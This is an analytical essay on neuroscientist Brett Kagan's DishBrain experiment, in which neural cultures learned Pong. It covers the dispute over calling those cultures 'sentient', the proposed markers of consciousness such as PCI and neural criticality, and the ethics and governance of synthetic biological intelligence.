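# Brett Kagan on the ethics of neural cultures that learn

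## DishBrain and the dispute over the word "sentience"

Brett Kagan is a neuroscientist at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that grows living nerve cells on silicon chips and connects them to computers. He was for years its chief scientific officer, the title ScienceBlog gave him. By October 2026, Nield (2026) was calling him co-founder and CEO in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*. He is best known for an experiment published in *Neuron* in 2022, in which nerve cells in a dish moved the paddle in a version of the arcade game Pong and got better at it. Around the same time, he began writing papers, several of them with ethicists, on how scientists ought to treat such cultures and how to govern the research. Nobody can yet answer the question underlying those papers, which is whether a dish of cells that learns could ever have experiences or matter morally for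 its own sake.

Kagan calls the field synthetic biological intelligence, or SBI. In Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023), *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, the term covers any deliberate combination of living neural tissue and silicon that is meant to produce goal-directed or otherwise intelligent behaviour outside an organism. This excludes brain implants, which connect a computer to a whole animal or person. Cortical Labs now sells and rents out an SBI machine, the CL1, which *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) describes as the first commercially available SBI platform. Each CL1 holds roughly 800,000 human neurons on a grid of 64 electrodes, according to *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026).

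### Where the neurons come from

The human cells are made from ordinary body cells, such as skin or blood cells, rather than taken from anyone's brain. A laboratory adds a few genes to return the body cells to a state like that of cells in an early embryo, which can become almost any tissue. Biologists call the results induced pluripotent stem cells. These cells keep dividing, so one small donation can supply a great many cultures.

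The DishBrain team turned stem cells into neurons in two ways. In one, they added a pair of chemical inhibitors that steer stem cells towards brain tissue. These cells went onto the chip after about a month and didn't fire widely until around day 80. In the other, they used a virus to carry a gene called NGN2 into the cells, which turned them more or less directly into neurons that were active within two to four weeks. The team also used an older method, taking neurons from the brains of mouse embryos. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues point out that making more cultures this way means killing more animals.

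Young neurons that settle on a flat surface form a thin sheet called a monolayer. If the technician instead spins them gently together and leaves them in a dish they cannot stick to, they assemble into a small ball of tissue called a neural organoid. Ethicists have worried mostly about organoids because they assume that more complex structures are more likely to have morally interesting properties. Kagan and colleagues object that cultures vary continuously in size and complexity, so sorting them into two categories hides much of that variation. Cell counts give this objection some support, since DishBrain's mouse monolayers started from about 800,000 cells, while *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence* (Nestor and Wilson, 2025) puts an organoid at 100,000 to 200,000 neurons.

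### Pong in a dish

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, used those mouse cultures alongside human ones, most of which began with about a million cells. Each culture grew on a chip dense with electrodes that could stimulate the cells and record their firing. Software linked the chip to a simplified Pong, forming a loop between the cells and the game.

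Eight electrodes served as a sensory area. The position of the active electrode showed the ball's height, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 a second as the ball came closer. The software read the firing in other parts of the chip, which the team had designated in advance as motor regions. Activity in one region moved the paddle up, and activity in the other moved it down. The cells had grown at random relative to this layout, so their wiring gave them no built-in advantage at the game. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 hertz for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and then the ball restarted in a random direction.

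To explain why noise could teach neurons, the team used the free energy principle, a theory that their co-author Karl Friston developed. It holds that any self-organising system that stays distinct from its surroundings tends to keep its sensory input predictable, which means keeping "surprise" low. If a system's internal model gives an input *o* the probability *p(o)*, the surprise of that input is −ln *p(o)*, which is large when the input is improbable. The system cannot calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce the variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. It can do this by revising the model or by acting on the world until the input fits the model. If the theory is right, a culture should drift towards the firing patterns that noise follows least often, which in this set-up are the patterns that return the ball.

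To test the prediction, the team compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen. The three controls were chips with nutrient fluid and no cells, live cultures that moved the paddle without any signal about the ball, and a program that moved the paddle using random noise. Across 399 sessions, only the cultures in the full game improved. Their average rally grew longer, with *t* = 6.15 for the mouse cells and 10.44 for the human cells. A *t* value measures how clearly a change stands out from the scatter between sessions, not how many more balls the paddle returned. If the human figure comes from a paired comparison over all 138 human sessions, the average gain was about 0.9 of a standard deviation. That is a solid effect, but the sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they were not 138 independent trials.

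The detailed results were more mixed than the headline finding. The human cultures began worse than the controls and finished better. On long rallies (more than three hits in a row), they finished ahead of the random program but not measurably ahead of the empty chips. A second experiment, of 486 sessions, is perhaps more informative. Some cultures received the usual feedback, some had a silent pause in its place, and for others the ball kept bouncing after a miss. All of them received signals about where the ball was. Only the cultures with the full feedback improved over the session, so information about the ball was not enough without consequences.

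The cultures seemed to start learning afresh each session, and the team found no robust improvement from one day to the next. The team also called the support for the free energy principle inconclusive. They did have good evidence that a flat sheet of neurons changes its activity in a useful direction within minutes when its firing affects the signals it receives. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, commenting for the Science Media Centre, called the work "super cool" and described what the cells did as simple circuit responses.

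### The objection

The paper's title, which says that neurons in a dish "learn and exhibit sentience", seemed to claim more than the experiment showed. In the introduction, the team defined sentience as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Most ethicists use the word to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. That capacity is a large part of why it is wrong to hurt a dog, and the experiment did not measure it.

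Thirty scientists objected in the same journal, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They challenged the DishBrain paper's "key claim", that a single layer of cortical neurons can display "intelligent and sentient behavior". The paper had received glowing press coverage but a widespread negative reaction among scientists, and they explained why that reaction "is legitimate and must be taken seriously". Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, which lists the others as signers who commented on the draft.

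Josepine Fernow summarizes the rest of the critics' case on The Ethics Blog. The critics argue that the terms misrepresent the findings and that the team oversold what the work would do for medicine and society. Journalists take their stories from abstracts and statements of significance, and scientists then amplify the same phrases in interviews. They also say exaggeration puts colleagues at risk as well as the public, because it distorts what researchers cite and eventually reduces trust in science.

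Some readers took the title the way the critics feared. A writer for the ethics-focused Prindle Institute wrote that the team claimed to have created the world's first "sentient" lab-grown brain. The neurologist Steven Novella, at The NESS (2022), doubted that the set-up should be called Pong at all, and found the sentience claim "far more misleading".

### The reply, and whether it works

All ten DishBrain authors signed the reply, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They denied any wish to create a stir and said that "sentience" was meant to be "deflationary". They explained that many everyday words have a plain technical sense in the literature on the free energy principle. "Surprise" means self-information, "beliefs" are probability distributions, and "sentient behaviour" is another such term. Such definitions are meant to make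 grand concepts testable. The authors said they had added an explicit definition of sentience to the peer-reviewed version after comments on an earlier draft. They also noted that scholars had already counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, many of which fitted their usage. They conceded that their introduction had left out earlier work that Balci and colleagues identified. They proposed that papers include glossaries and that the field eventually agree on a shared nomenclature.

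This view has considerable merit. Scientists often give ordinary words technical meanings, and no one accuses physicists of hype for using "work" this way. The DishBrain team also didn't invent the broad sense of "sentience". *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* notes that some people apply the word to anything that responds to stimuli, including plants. A testable definition is also more useful to a laboratory than one that nobody knows how to test.

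A stipulated definition settles whether a claim is true in the intended sense, but Balci and colleagues also objected to what people would take the claim to mean, and most of those people saw the title without the definition. "Deflating" a word means lowering what it requires, which only works on readers who know this has been done. Everyone else assumes the usual, more demanding sense and concludes that the dish has met it. "Surprise" carries no such risk, since nobody thinks we owe anything to a system because its self-information is high, whereas people use "sentience" to decide what may be done to an animal.

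The definition also creates a problem for the title, which could have left out "and exhibit sentience" without omitting any result. If sentience is only adaptive responsiveness, then neurons that learn from feedback are already sentient, and the phrase adds almost nothing to "learn". If the phrase does add something, the experiment didn't show it.

The evidence in the reply is weaker than it looks. The team cited a sentiment analysis in which under 9 per cent of the response to their work was negative. That measures whether people liked the work, and a reader could like it while misunderstanding what the team meant by "sentient". The team also wrote that other researchers had found their formal definitions useful, citing Pereira, Garcia and Muotri (2023), *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*. But for Pereira and colleagues, sentience requires both perceiving a stimulus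 and "forming a feeling" that guides the response. They do not require the feeling to be conscious, which puts them closer to Kagan than to most ethicists. They do require more than responsiveness, however, so even sympathetic specialists had not agreed on the technical meaning.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids the term "sentience" and writes about "consciousness" instead. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, cites Kagan's papers as examples of one usage of "sentience" and contrasts it with the usage that refers to good or bad feelings. Nestor and Wilson accept that most researchers in organoid intelligence, the programme that seeks learning and computation in organoids, use the word in a thin sense. But they fear that loose talk will lead to restrictions on useful research over capacities the tissue doesn't have. Such restrictions may affect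 the people who introduced the ambiguity.

### A vocabulary by committee

Kagan followed up on the promise of a shared nomenclature with *Towards a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024), which invited researchers to agree on terms by a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer open questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, revise their own and repeat the process. Language models such as GPT-4 Turbo would collect existing definitions as a starting point, and a weighted majority vote would decide any term on which the group stayed split. Authors would also state whether they were using a word empirically, for something measurable, or in a "nominally qualitative" way, for something subjective. "Learning" is in the first group, while "phenomenal consciousness" (there being something it is like to be the system) is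 in the second for now, because no one has a robust measure of it.

Kagan and colleagues concede more to the critics in the proposal than they did in the letter. They accept that language is "value laden" and that a choice of term can have normative implications. The year before, they had suggested glossaries as a short-term remedy, but they now say, much as the critics had, that glossaries would put "an onerous burden on the readers, especially non-experts".

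Whether the proposal would work depends on what the experts decided. If they chose to flag "sentience" as an empirical term, the flag would sit in the body of a paper, as the 2022 definition did, and headline writers would drop it just as quickly. If they agreed to keep the word for felt experience, they would need no flag. The invitation sensibly includes philosophers, bioethicists and historians as well as laboratory scientists, but it leaves out newspaper readers. Karen Rommelfanger, Khara Ramos and Arleen Salles had raised this problem in a further letter to *Neuron*, also described by Fernow, when they asked whether scientists can responsibly treat their peers as the only audience that counts. Commercial interests also work against restraint. Kagan holds shares in Cortical Labs, whose website advertises "Artificial Actual Intelligence" and neurons that "taught themselves how to play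 Pong".

Since then the company's cultures have played the shooting game Doom, and Nield reports that in 2026 one steered a robot dog towards a target on a simple map. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), including Kagan, describe a related project in which 26 cultures searched for "food" in a simulated six-by-six grid. The researchers tested about 1,300 ways of encoding the signals over more than 4,000 hours. Twelve of these encodings produced consistent learning, and with them the cultures outscored a deep Q-network, a standard learning program, given the same number of practice steps.

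## Can consciousness be detected in a neural culture?

A culture that gets better at Pong responds usefully to signals, but this doesn't show whether it has experiences. In *Mapping the Ethical Issues of Brain Organoid Research and Application*, Sawai, Hayashi and colleagues (2021) considered how to detect consciousness in brain organoids. People can report what they experience, and some patients who cannot speak can still imagine a scene on request while doctors record their brain activity. An organoid can do neither, so the team looked for theories and measures that don't require the subject's cooperation.

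They discussed integrated information theory (IIT) more than any other theory. It holds that consciousness amounts to integrating a certain amount of information. Other laboratories had already recorded synchronised firing in organoids, and even waves resembling those of premature babies. If IIT is right, this activity might be enough for consciousness, even in an organoid with no link to the outside world. Sawai and colleagues added that many scientists do not accept IIT. They thought the perturbational complexity index (PCI), a clinical measure with roots in IIT, was useful whether or not the theory is true.

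Kagan, Duc and colleagues (2022) replied in *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World*. They treated the article as a proposal to test organoids with the PCI, which is not quite fair. Sawai and colleagues had written that the index "would not work in very different neural structures such as a brain organoid", and had called it a proof of principle that scientists can develop markers of consciousness. The reply changed this to "a proof of principle for consciousness". Others do want to use the index on organoids. *‘Consciousnessoids’* calls it a promising way to analyse them, and *Beyond mimicry*, from January 2026, proposes extending it to organoids and digital systems.

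### Responding without experiencing

Kagan and colleagues' main example is type 1 blindsight, a neurological condition in which people can take in visual information, process it and act on it while reporting that they see nothing. These people are visually "sentient" by the DishBrain team's definition, but they have no visual experience.

This defeats any argument that a culture has experiences just because it plays Pong, and Kagan and colleagues, now including Sawai, used it again in 2023. It doesn't show that a culture lacks experiences. Doctors know that these patients lack visual experience because the patients say so, and a culture can't tell anyone whether it has experiences. The patients are also conscious people who have lost one kind of experience, so they don't show that a whole system could learn with no experience at all.

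The reply to IIT is weaker. Kagan and colleagues pointed out that the theory also concerns how well a system comes to match the causal structure of its environment, and an organoid in a bare dish has no contact with an environment. But dreamers have experiences even though they are largely cut off from the world. And if contact with an environment did matter, that would be a reason to think Kagan's own cultures are conscious, since they move a paddle to hit a ball.

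### How the index works

To measure the PCI, a clinician sends a magnetic pulse into the patient's cortex while electrodes on the scalp record the response. Software estimates which parts of the cortex became active and when, then writes a 1 for each place and moment where activity reliably follows the pulse over many repetitions, and a 0 everywhere else. The harder this grid of digits is to compress, the higher the score. The score is low if the pulse activates only nearby tissue, which leaves the grid mostly zeros, or if it sets off one large uniform wave, which makes the grid repetitive. A high score requires a response that spreads widely and varies from place to place.

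The Lempel-Ziv count measures compressibility by dividing a string into phrases from left to right and counting them. Each phrase ends at the first digit that makes it impossible to copy the whole phrase from what came before. A copy can reuse digits it has just produced, so a single 0 can generate any number of further 0s.

| String of 16 digits | Phrases | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0, 000000000000000 | 2 |
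| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0001101001000101 | 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101 | 6 |

(The final 101 has occurred before, but the string runs out there, so it counts as a phrase.) To compare grids of different sizes, researchers divide the count by roughly what a random string would give. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* sets out the formula, which amounts to

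PCI = *c* · log₂*L* / (*L* · *H*),

where *c* is the count, *L* the number of digits and *H* the entropy of the mix of ones and zeros, which is highest when they are equally common. The approximation needs long strings, so the raw counts are the better guide for these three. Nothing in the calculation refers to neurons. The digits could record brain activity, coin tosses or the positions of ants.

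The index has a good record in people. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) used a cutoff of 0.31, which in earlier work had perfectly separated people who were awake, dreaming or under ketamine from people in dreamless sleep or under other anaesthetics. Among the study's brain-injured patients, 11 of the 12 with minimal signs of consciousness scored above the cutoff, as did 4 of the 11 who showed only reflexes. The team could follow up three patients in that last group, and one had begun to show signs of consciousness within six months. Some unresponsive patients may have experiences, which is the reverse of blindsight, where patients respond to things they don't consciously see.

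### The ant nest

Kagan and colleagues accept the PCI as a correlate of consciousness in people but object to applying it to other systems. They illustrate the problem with a drawing of an ant nest. Disturbing the nest makes the ants' arrangement more complex, so a grid of their positions could yield a higher count, but few people would conclude that the nest as a whole had experiences.

The drawing leaves out one of the index's safeguards. Disorder raises a Lempel-Ziv count, so television static would score higher than any brain on that count alone. The PCI prevents this by discarding any activity that the pulse doesn't reliably cause. *Consciousness and complexity* defends perturbation for a similar reason, that it helps distinguish a single system of interacting parts from a collection of independent ones. Ants that scattered differently each time would therefore score low. But ants also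 alarm one another, and if their response were widespread, varied and repeatable, the nest could score high on the full procedure too. A follower of IIT would then have to accept that the nest is slightly conscious or explain why it isn't a single system. A doctor doesn't face this problem, because she already knows that her patient has the kind of brain that can be conscious. Kagan's point is that nobody knows this about a culture.

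*General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that the PCI also falls sharply in rats when they are anaesthetised. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (2021), Colombi, Nieus and colleagues adapted the index to flat cultures of rat neurons, using electrodes in the dish to deliver the pulses. In nine experiments they added carbachol, a drug that mimics part of the brain's chemistry of arousal. The cultures' spontaneous activity became markedly more complex, but the PCI rose only moderately, unlike in brain slices and intact brains. The team suggested that a high PCI may require a circuit architecture that these cultures lack.

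Researchers can calculate a PCI score for a dish, but it is hard to know what the score means. The cutoff of 0.31 comes from scalp recordings of whole brains, and there is no reason to expect it to apply to spikes from a few dozen electrodes. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) disagree with Kagan about much else, but in *Playing Brains* they think it would be "entirely unclear" how to interpret a PCI score for DishBrain.

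### Testing markers from the dish upwards

*Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States* (2024), by Kagan, Loeffler and two colleagues, proposes a way to test any such marker. To learn whether a person experienced a stimulus, a researcher usually needs the person to report it. Reporting involves language or movement, which produce neural activity of their own, as do attention and memory. Separating all this from the activity that belongs to the experience is close to impossible. A culture is far simpler, so it can at least show which signals arise without a complex brain.

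They propose an approach they call "experimental neuroethics", in which researchers look for each candidate marker in people, in animals and in cultures of rising complexity, and note where it appears. If a marker appears in people but careful work fails to find it in animals or cultures, it may depend on structures that only humans have. If it appears in a culture only after researchers make the tissue more complex or change the stimulation, those changes suggest what the marker requires.

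Their main example is neural criticality, a state in which activity is balanced between order and disorder. Near the critical point, each active neuron activates about one more on average, so a burst of firing neither dies out at once nor spreads through the whole network. Other researchers had linked this state to attention, fluid intelligence and waking consciousness, and some had proposed it as a clinical index of consciousness.

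Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023), in *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, looked for criticality in DishBrain recordings. They compared 192 sessions of Pong with 116 sessions of rest, from 14 cultures. At rest the cells' firing still moved the paddle, but the cells received no signals about the game. The team picked out "avalanches", cascades of firing above a threshold, and measured three things:

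- The branching ratio compares the number of active neurons at one moment with the number at the next. It is 1 at criticality.
- The deviation from criticality coefficient tests a mathematical relation. In a critical network the frequency of avalanches falls with their size *S* as *S*^−τ and with their duration *D* as *D*^−α, and their average size grows as *D*^β, where β = (α − 1)/(τ − 1). The coefficient is the gap between this predicted β and the β that fits the recordings, so it is 0 at criticality.
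- The shape collapse error, also 0 at criticality, measures how far long and short avalanches depart from a common profile.

On all three measures, the cultures were closer to criticality while playing than at rest. A program could tell play from rest with 92 per cent accuracy using these measures alone. The link with skill was much weaker. The branching ratio had a correlation of 0.24 with the ratio of hits to misses, which accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation between sessions.

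Further recordings, from 41 cultures in all, compared different consequences for missing the ball:

| Condition | Sessions | Deviation from criticality | Branching ratio | Hits per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 209 | 2.010 | 0.914 | 0.749 |
| Usual feedback | 113 | 0.311 | 0.956 | 0.898 |
| Silence in place of feedback | 119 | 0.217 | 0.970 | 0.868 |
| Ball bounces on after a miss | 95 | 0.414 | 0.960 | 0.787 |

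The cultures in the bottom row faced no consequences for a miss and did not play measurably better than resting ones. They still came close to criticality, so structured input may be enough to produce it without any learning. Habibollahi and colleagues noted that bird flocks and insect swarms also move in critical patterns, presumably without any collective cognition.

### Does the argument against criticality work?

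Kagan and colleagues concluded from these results that criticality is unsuitable as a "standalone marker" for anything as complex as phenomenal consciousness. The recordings show that a monolayer can be near-critical, but the conclusion also requires that monolayers are not conscious, and the recordings provide no evidence either way. The only support for that premise in the 2024 paper is an appeal to what "most" people would think of so simple a system. Someone convinced that criticality is sufficient for consciousness could accept every number in the table and conclude that monolayers have some faint experience while they play. The ant nest argument has the same gap.

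There is a good reply if we conclude only that the marker has lost much of its support. Scientists took criticality seriously because it accompanies waking consciousness in people. But waking brains also take in a lot of structured information, and the dish experiments suggest that structured information by itself pushes neurons towards criticality. If so, we should expect criticality in waking people whether or not it has anything to do with experience. This argument doesn't depend on whether monolayers are conscious, but it does depend on incoming information explaining the pattern in people too, which nobody has shown. Habibollahi and colleagues point out that regions of a living brain still receive input from one another even under anaesthesia.

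Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that a monolayer is conscious is one in 1,000, and that nine in ten conscious systems show a certain marker. If only one in ten non-conscious systems shows it, finding it in a monolayer raises the chance to about one in 110. If nine in ten non-conscious systems show it, finding it leaves the chance unchanged. The marker is therefore useful only if it is less common among non-conscious systems, and researchers can only estimate how common it is there from systems they already agree are not conscious. Most people would agree that a flock of birds, as a whole, is not conscious, but whether cultures are conscious is the question the research is supposed to answer.

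Another risk is that the method can only give one answer. If a dish lacks a marker, researchers can take that as evidence that it isn't conscious, and if the marker is present, they can conclude that it was a poor marker. Kagan and colleagues do expect that cultures may one day show "hallmarks" of morally relevant states, which would call for stricter ethical consideration. For the method to detect such states, they would need to say in advance which findings would count. Several independent markers that appeared together above some level of complexity, and never below it, would be much harder to dismiss than criticality was.

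Goddard, Tomaskovic-Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, describe an explanatory gap between observing activity in an organoid and attributing consciousness to it. Boyd, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, warns in *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* (2024) that consciousness could also be overlooked. An organoid's wiring can diverge a long way from a brain's, so it might be conscious by other means and show none of the human markers.

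### The trouble with looking for the line

If researchers in the programme found the level of complexity at which consciousness begins, they would probably have done so by making something conscious. McKeown (2023) describes this dilemma in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*. Scientists who look for the line between conscious and non-conscious organoids risk creating organoids that suffer, but if they don't look, they may cause suffering without knowing it, like blindfolded players who can't see where they are sticking the pin.

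McKeown considers two options. Scientists could deliberately create consciousness to learn what conditions it requires, then keep all later organoids below that threshold. Or they could continue medical research, accepting that some organoids may become conscious, without committing to stop if that happens. McKeown prefers the second option because the knowledge gained from the first might go unused. Good models of brain disease will probably need assembloids, which join several organoids into a larger system, and some may need tissue that can undergo stress. Researchers who want those models could not promise to stay below the threshold.

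Kagan's programme is closer to the course that McKeown rejects, but it has the advantage of starting with simple cultures. If researchers add complexity in small steps and check for consciousness at each one, the first conscious culture should be only slightly more complex than the minimum needed for experience, and they need not make many like it. This only helps if they have a marker that works, so the problem with criticality applies here too. Part of the work of developing a marker also creates no new conscious subjects, since researchers calibrated the PCI by recording people awake, asleep and under anaesthesia.

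### Measuring good and bad experience

Even a reliable test for consciousness might not detect what matters morally. Sawai and colleagues imagine an organoid with a well-developed visual cortex but no pain system. Some philosophers think that any conscious experience gives a being moral status, which means that it matters for its own sake. Others think that only experiences that are good or bad for the being give it moral status. On that view, an organoid that only saw colours would have no moral status.

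In their 2023 paper, Kagan and colleagues take up a suggestion from the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, one of Sawai's co-authors, that moral status depends on "evaluative sophistication" rather than intelligence. They use the term to mean the capacity for a wide range of good and bad experiences. An SBI system as intelligent as a person would not have moral status just because of its intelligence, though they allow that the neural architecture behind it might also make richer experiences possible. The emphasis on range could mislead, because it would still be wrong to hurt a creature that could feel only pain.

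A suitable test would have to establish whether a system treats some of its own states as better or worse than others, and how many kinds of better and worse it can tell apart. Neither the PCI nor criticality can do this, because neither indicates whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. Boyd suggests that an animal with a simple, decentralised nervous system, such as a jellyfish, can react to harm without suffering. Frustration may require more, because the animal has to learn what to expect in a situation and register that things have turned out worse. Boyd hypothesises that this takes recurrent circuits, in which later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones, as they do in insects. Flat cultures have more in common with the jellyfish. Looking for a "pain region" would not work as a test either, since the processing of good and bad is spread widely across the adult brain.

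Milford and colleagues think the DishBrain team's own theory, the free energy principle, implies that neural cultures are closer to having bad experiences than the team admits. In a version of the principle that Mark Solms developed, partly with Friston, rising uncertainty feels unpleasant and falling uncertainty feels pleasant. The noise that follows a missed ball is unpredictable by design. Milford and colleagues doubt that a million neurons are complex enough to feel this, but they think a more refined system might be. Following the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, they add that a system can suffer only if it has a model of itself, so that it experiences the bad state as its own, and if it cannot distance itself from that state.

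A laboratory could test some of this by checking whether a culture forms expectations, whether its response to the same noise depends on what it expected, and whether it will give up something else to avoid the noise. But a thermostat also detects a gap between its set temperature and the room's, and acts to close it. So the test would have to distinguish a culture that feels bad when it misses the ball from one that only corrects its aim.

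## Precaution, or ethics that develops with the research?

There is no test yet for suffering in a culture, so researchers must decide how to treat cultures without knowing what they experience, if anything. Sawai and colleagues had recommended the precautionary principle, the rule that a serious possible harm can justify protective measures even without proof of the harm. In their 2022 commentary, Kagan and colleagues replied that applying this rule to organoids now would be undesirable and perhaps unethical.

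### The 2022 case

They write that the principle does not call for action "without any evidence for consciousness". This is reasonable, since nobody can prove that a rock isn't conscious, and a rule that covered every imaginable harm would forbid nearly everything. But a few lines later they object to precaution without "clear evidence of consciousness", a much stricter standard, even though precaution is meant for cases where the evidence is unclear. They also argue that the PCI cannot reveal consciousness in an organoid and that researchers need better techniques. If no available test could detect consciousness, we would lack clear evidence of it even if organoids were conscious, so its absence is only weak evidence that they aren't.

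The commentary nevertheless ends by describing organoids as a research model "that does not experience suffering". Kagan and colleagues couldn't know this without the tests they said were missing. They may have meant that suffering is very unlikely in such simple tissue, which is a sensible estimate. In 2024 Kagan and colleagues wrote more carefully that no evidence exists that simple cultures can have morally relevant traits. Cortical Labs had taken a very different tone in its publicity, declaring in a 2021 post quoted by Milford and colleagues that "we don't know what we're making".

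The commentary also denies that human origin alone earns a culture extra protection. Human neurons had outperformed mouse neurons at Pong, but Kagan and colleagues called the difference "minimal and quantitative only". This part of the argument seems right, because if a mouse culture and a human culture had the same capacities, it is hard to see why we could hurt one and not the other, and nobody protects human skin cells for their own sake. Milford and colleagues point to the Warnock Committee, which considered the status of human embryos in Britain. They say the committee relied on human origin together with the potential to feel pain and to become an individual person. They think DishBrain arguably meets the first two conditions. However, their evidence that it could feel pain is that it responds to signals, and blindsight shows that a response need not involve any feeling.

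### Organoids and arthropods

Kagan and colleagues would instead treat each culture like an organism of similar complexity. They compared flat cultures to Hydrozoa, simple animals related to jellyfish, and thought even the most complex organoids were best compared to arthropods, such as insects, spiders and crabs. They added that most countries give arthropods little or no dedicated ethical protection.

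That last remark describes the law, which has been changing, and leaves open what arthropods deserve. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a British report from May 2026, describes how the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues assessed crabs, lobsters, octopuses and their relatives against eight criteria concerning the nervous system and behaviour. Their work influenced Britain's decision to give these animals statutory protection. Crabs are arthropods, so anyone who accepts the commentary's comparison now has a reason to give complex organoids some protection too. Birch and Heather Browning have suggested bringing organoids under the law on animal research.

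Scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met at Asilomar in California in November 2025 to discuss oversight of the field. According to the conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, an organoid can now contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, and scientists increasingly regard honeybees as potentially sentient, or capable of feeling.

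However, a neuron count is little help in understanding how the neurons work together. A bee's brain evolved to guide a body. Participants at Asilomar noted that organoids in a dish have no sense organs, no way to act on the world and no internal state to regulate, so an organoid with as many neurons as a bee may be much less likely to feel anything. The comparison is therefore weak evidence both for and against feeling in organoids. It is weaker still for a Pong-playing culture, which can sense and act crudely but has far less structure than a bee.

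### The animals that cultures might replace

The commentary's best argument is that restricting organoids could prolong experiments on rodents and monkeys, which we have good reason to believe can suffer. Organoids can replace these animals in some experiments.

How strong this is depends on how many animals the cultures spare. Suppose that one experiment on a mouse causes an amount of suffering *m*, that a conscious culture would suffer an amount *s*, and that the chance of its being conscious is *p*. If each experiment on a culture spares *r* experiments on mice, the culture is the better choice when

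*p* · *s* < *r* · *m*.

If each culture replaces one mouse, *r* is 1, and using the culture is better unless it would suffer more than the mouse. If it takes 1,000 cultures to spare one mouse, and a conscious culture would suffer a tenth as much as a mouse, using cultures is better only if *p* is below one in 100. If the work spares no animals, *r* is 0 and the argument does not support it.

The real value of *r* is uncertain. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that screening drugs on organoids could reduce the number of compounds that go on to animal tests. But scientists also transplant organoids into animals, which may increase demand for them. Many laboratories grow organoids in Matrigel, a gel that comes from mouse tumours, and one mouse yields enough for 64 to 192 organoids. Researchers used joined organoids to study Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, and found a drug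 that corrected the abnormal movement of neurons during development. The organoids let them watch this movement, which they could hardly have done in a womb. The drug then went into safety tests in animals.

For some of Cortical Labs' uses, such as training cultures to play Doom or renting them out as processors, *r* is close to zero because nobody would otherwise have used an animal. The argument from animals therefore supports testing drugs on cultures much more strongly than it supports using them as computers.

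### The two principles of 2023

In 2023 Sawai, whose article the commentary had criticised, joined Kagan and colleagues as a co-author of Kagan's next paper on the subject. In New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, an interview about the new paper, Kagan said that some of its authors had earlier been "basically calling for prohibition", but had accepted his corrections and now saw huge ethical potential in the field. The commentary had described Sawai's article more mildly, as a proposal for regulation and precaution. The joint paper treats the moral status of cultures as an open question and gives no assurance that they don't suffer.

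It generalizes the argument about animals into the subsidiarity principle, under which researchers should experiment on whatever has the lowest moral status. Ethicists had already used the principle to argue against using embryonic stem cells where less contested cells would do. Kagan and colleagues conclude that scientists should use SBI systems in place of animals wherever possible.

Researchers can follow this rule without knowing a culture's exact status, because they only need to judge that it is probably lower than a mouse's. The rule also applies within the field, so researchers should not use an organoid where a monolayer would be enough, or neurons where an ordinary chip would be. Kagan and colleagues expected SBI to move towards organoids in search of greater capability. By their own principle, each move would need a reason why simpler tissue wasn't enough.

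For computing, their main reason is energy. They compare the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with Fujitsu's K supercomputer, which needs 9.9 million watts. The figures show that brains are efficient, but a CL1 has roughly a hundred-thousandth as many neurons and can't do a supercomputer's work. Its users would have to show that it saves energy on a task a chip could also perform.

The other principle, anticipatory governance, means steering a technology while it develops. Kagan and colleagues recommend it where nobody can reliably predict the risks and benefits, and where specialists may not agree on what the technology is. Their first step is a shared vocabulary. Researchers would then look for ways to measure morally relevant properties, while scientists, ethicists and the public discuss which properties matter and where to set boundaries. They could then identify the uses with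 the most benefit for the least risk, and would revise their conclusions as evidence came in.

Kagan and colleagues would rather develop ethics alongside the research than prohibit the research. They argue that prohibition pays too little attention to what the technology could achieve and could prevent scientists from learning what they need to know. They think suitable measures of moral status can probably be identified "only through further development." This argument has some merit, because studying how a marker changes with complexity requires making cultures of different complexity. But development can still have limits, since a small number of experiments designed to test markers could provide that knowledge, and selling machines to anyone who wants one adds little to it.

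The order of the steps is also a problem. The paper puts the weighing of benefits and risks after researchers have gained the necessary understanding, but products can reach customers long before then, as the CL1 did.

### What would make researchers stop?

In 2024 Kagan and colleagues wrote that serious ethical reflection should accompany new technology and "ideally" precede it. This can be reconciled with the claim that only further development will yield the necessary measures, because researchers can say now what they would do if they detected suffering in a culture, even though they can't yet say how they would detect it.

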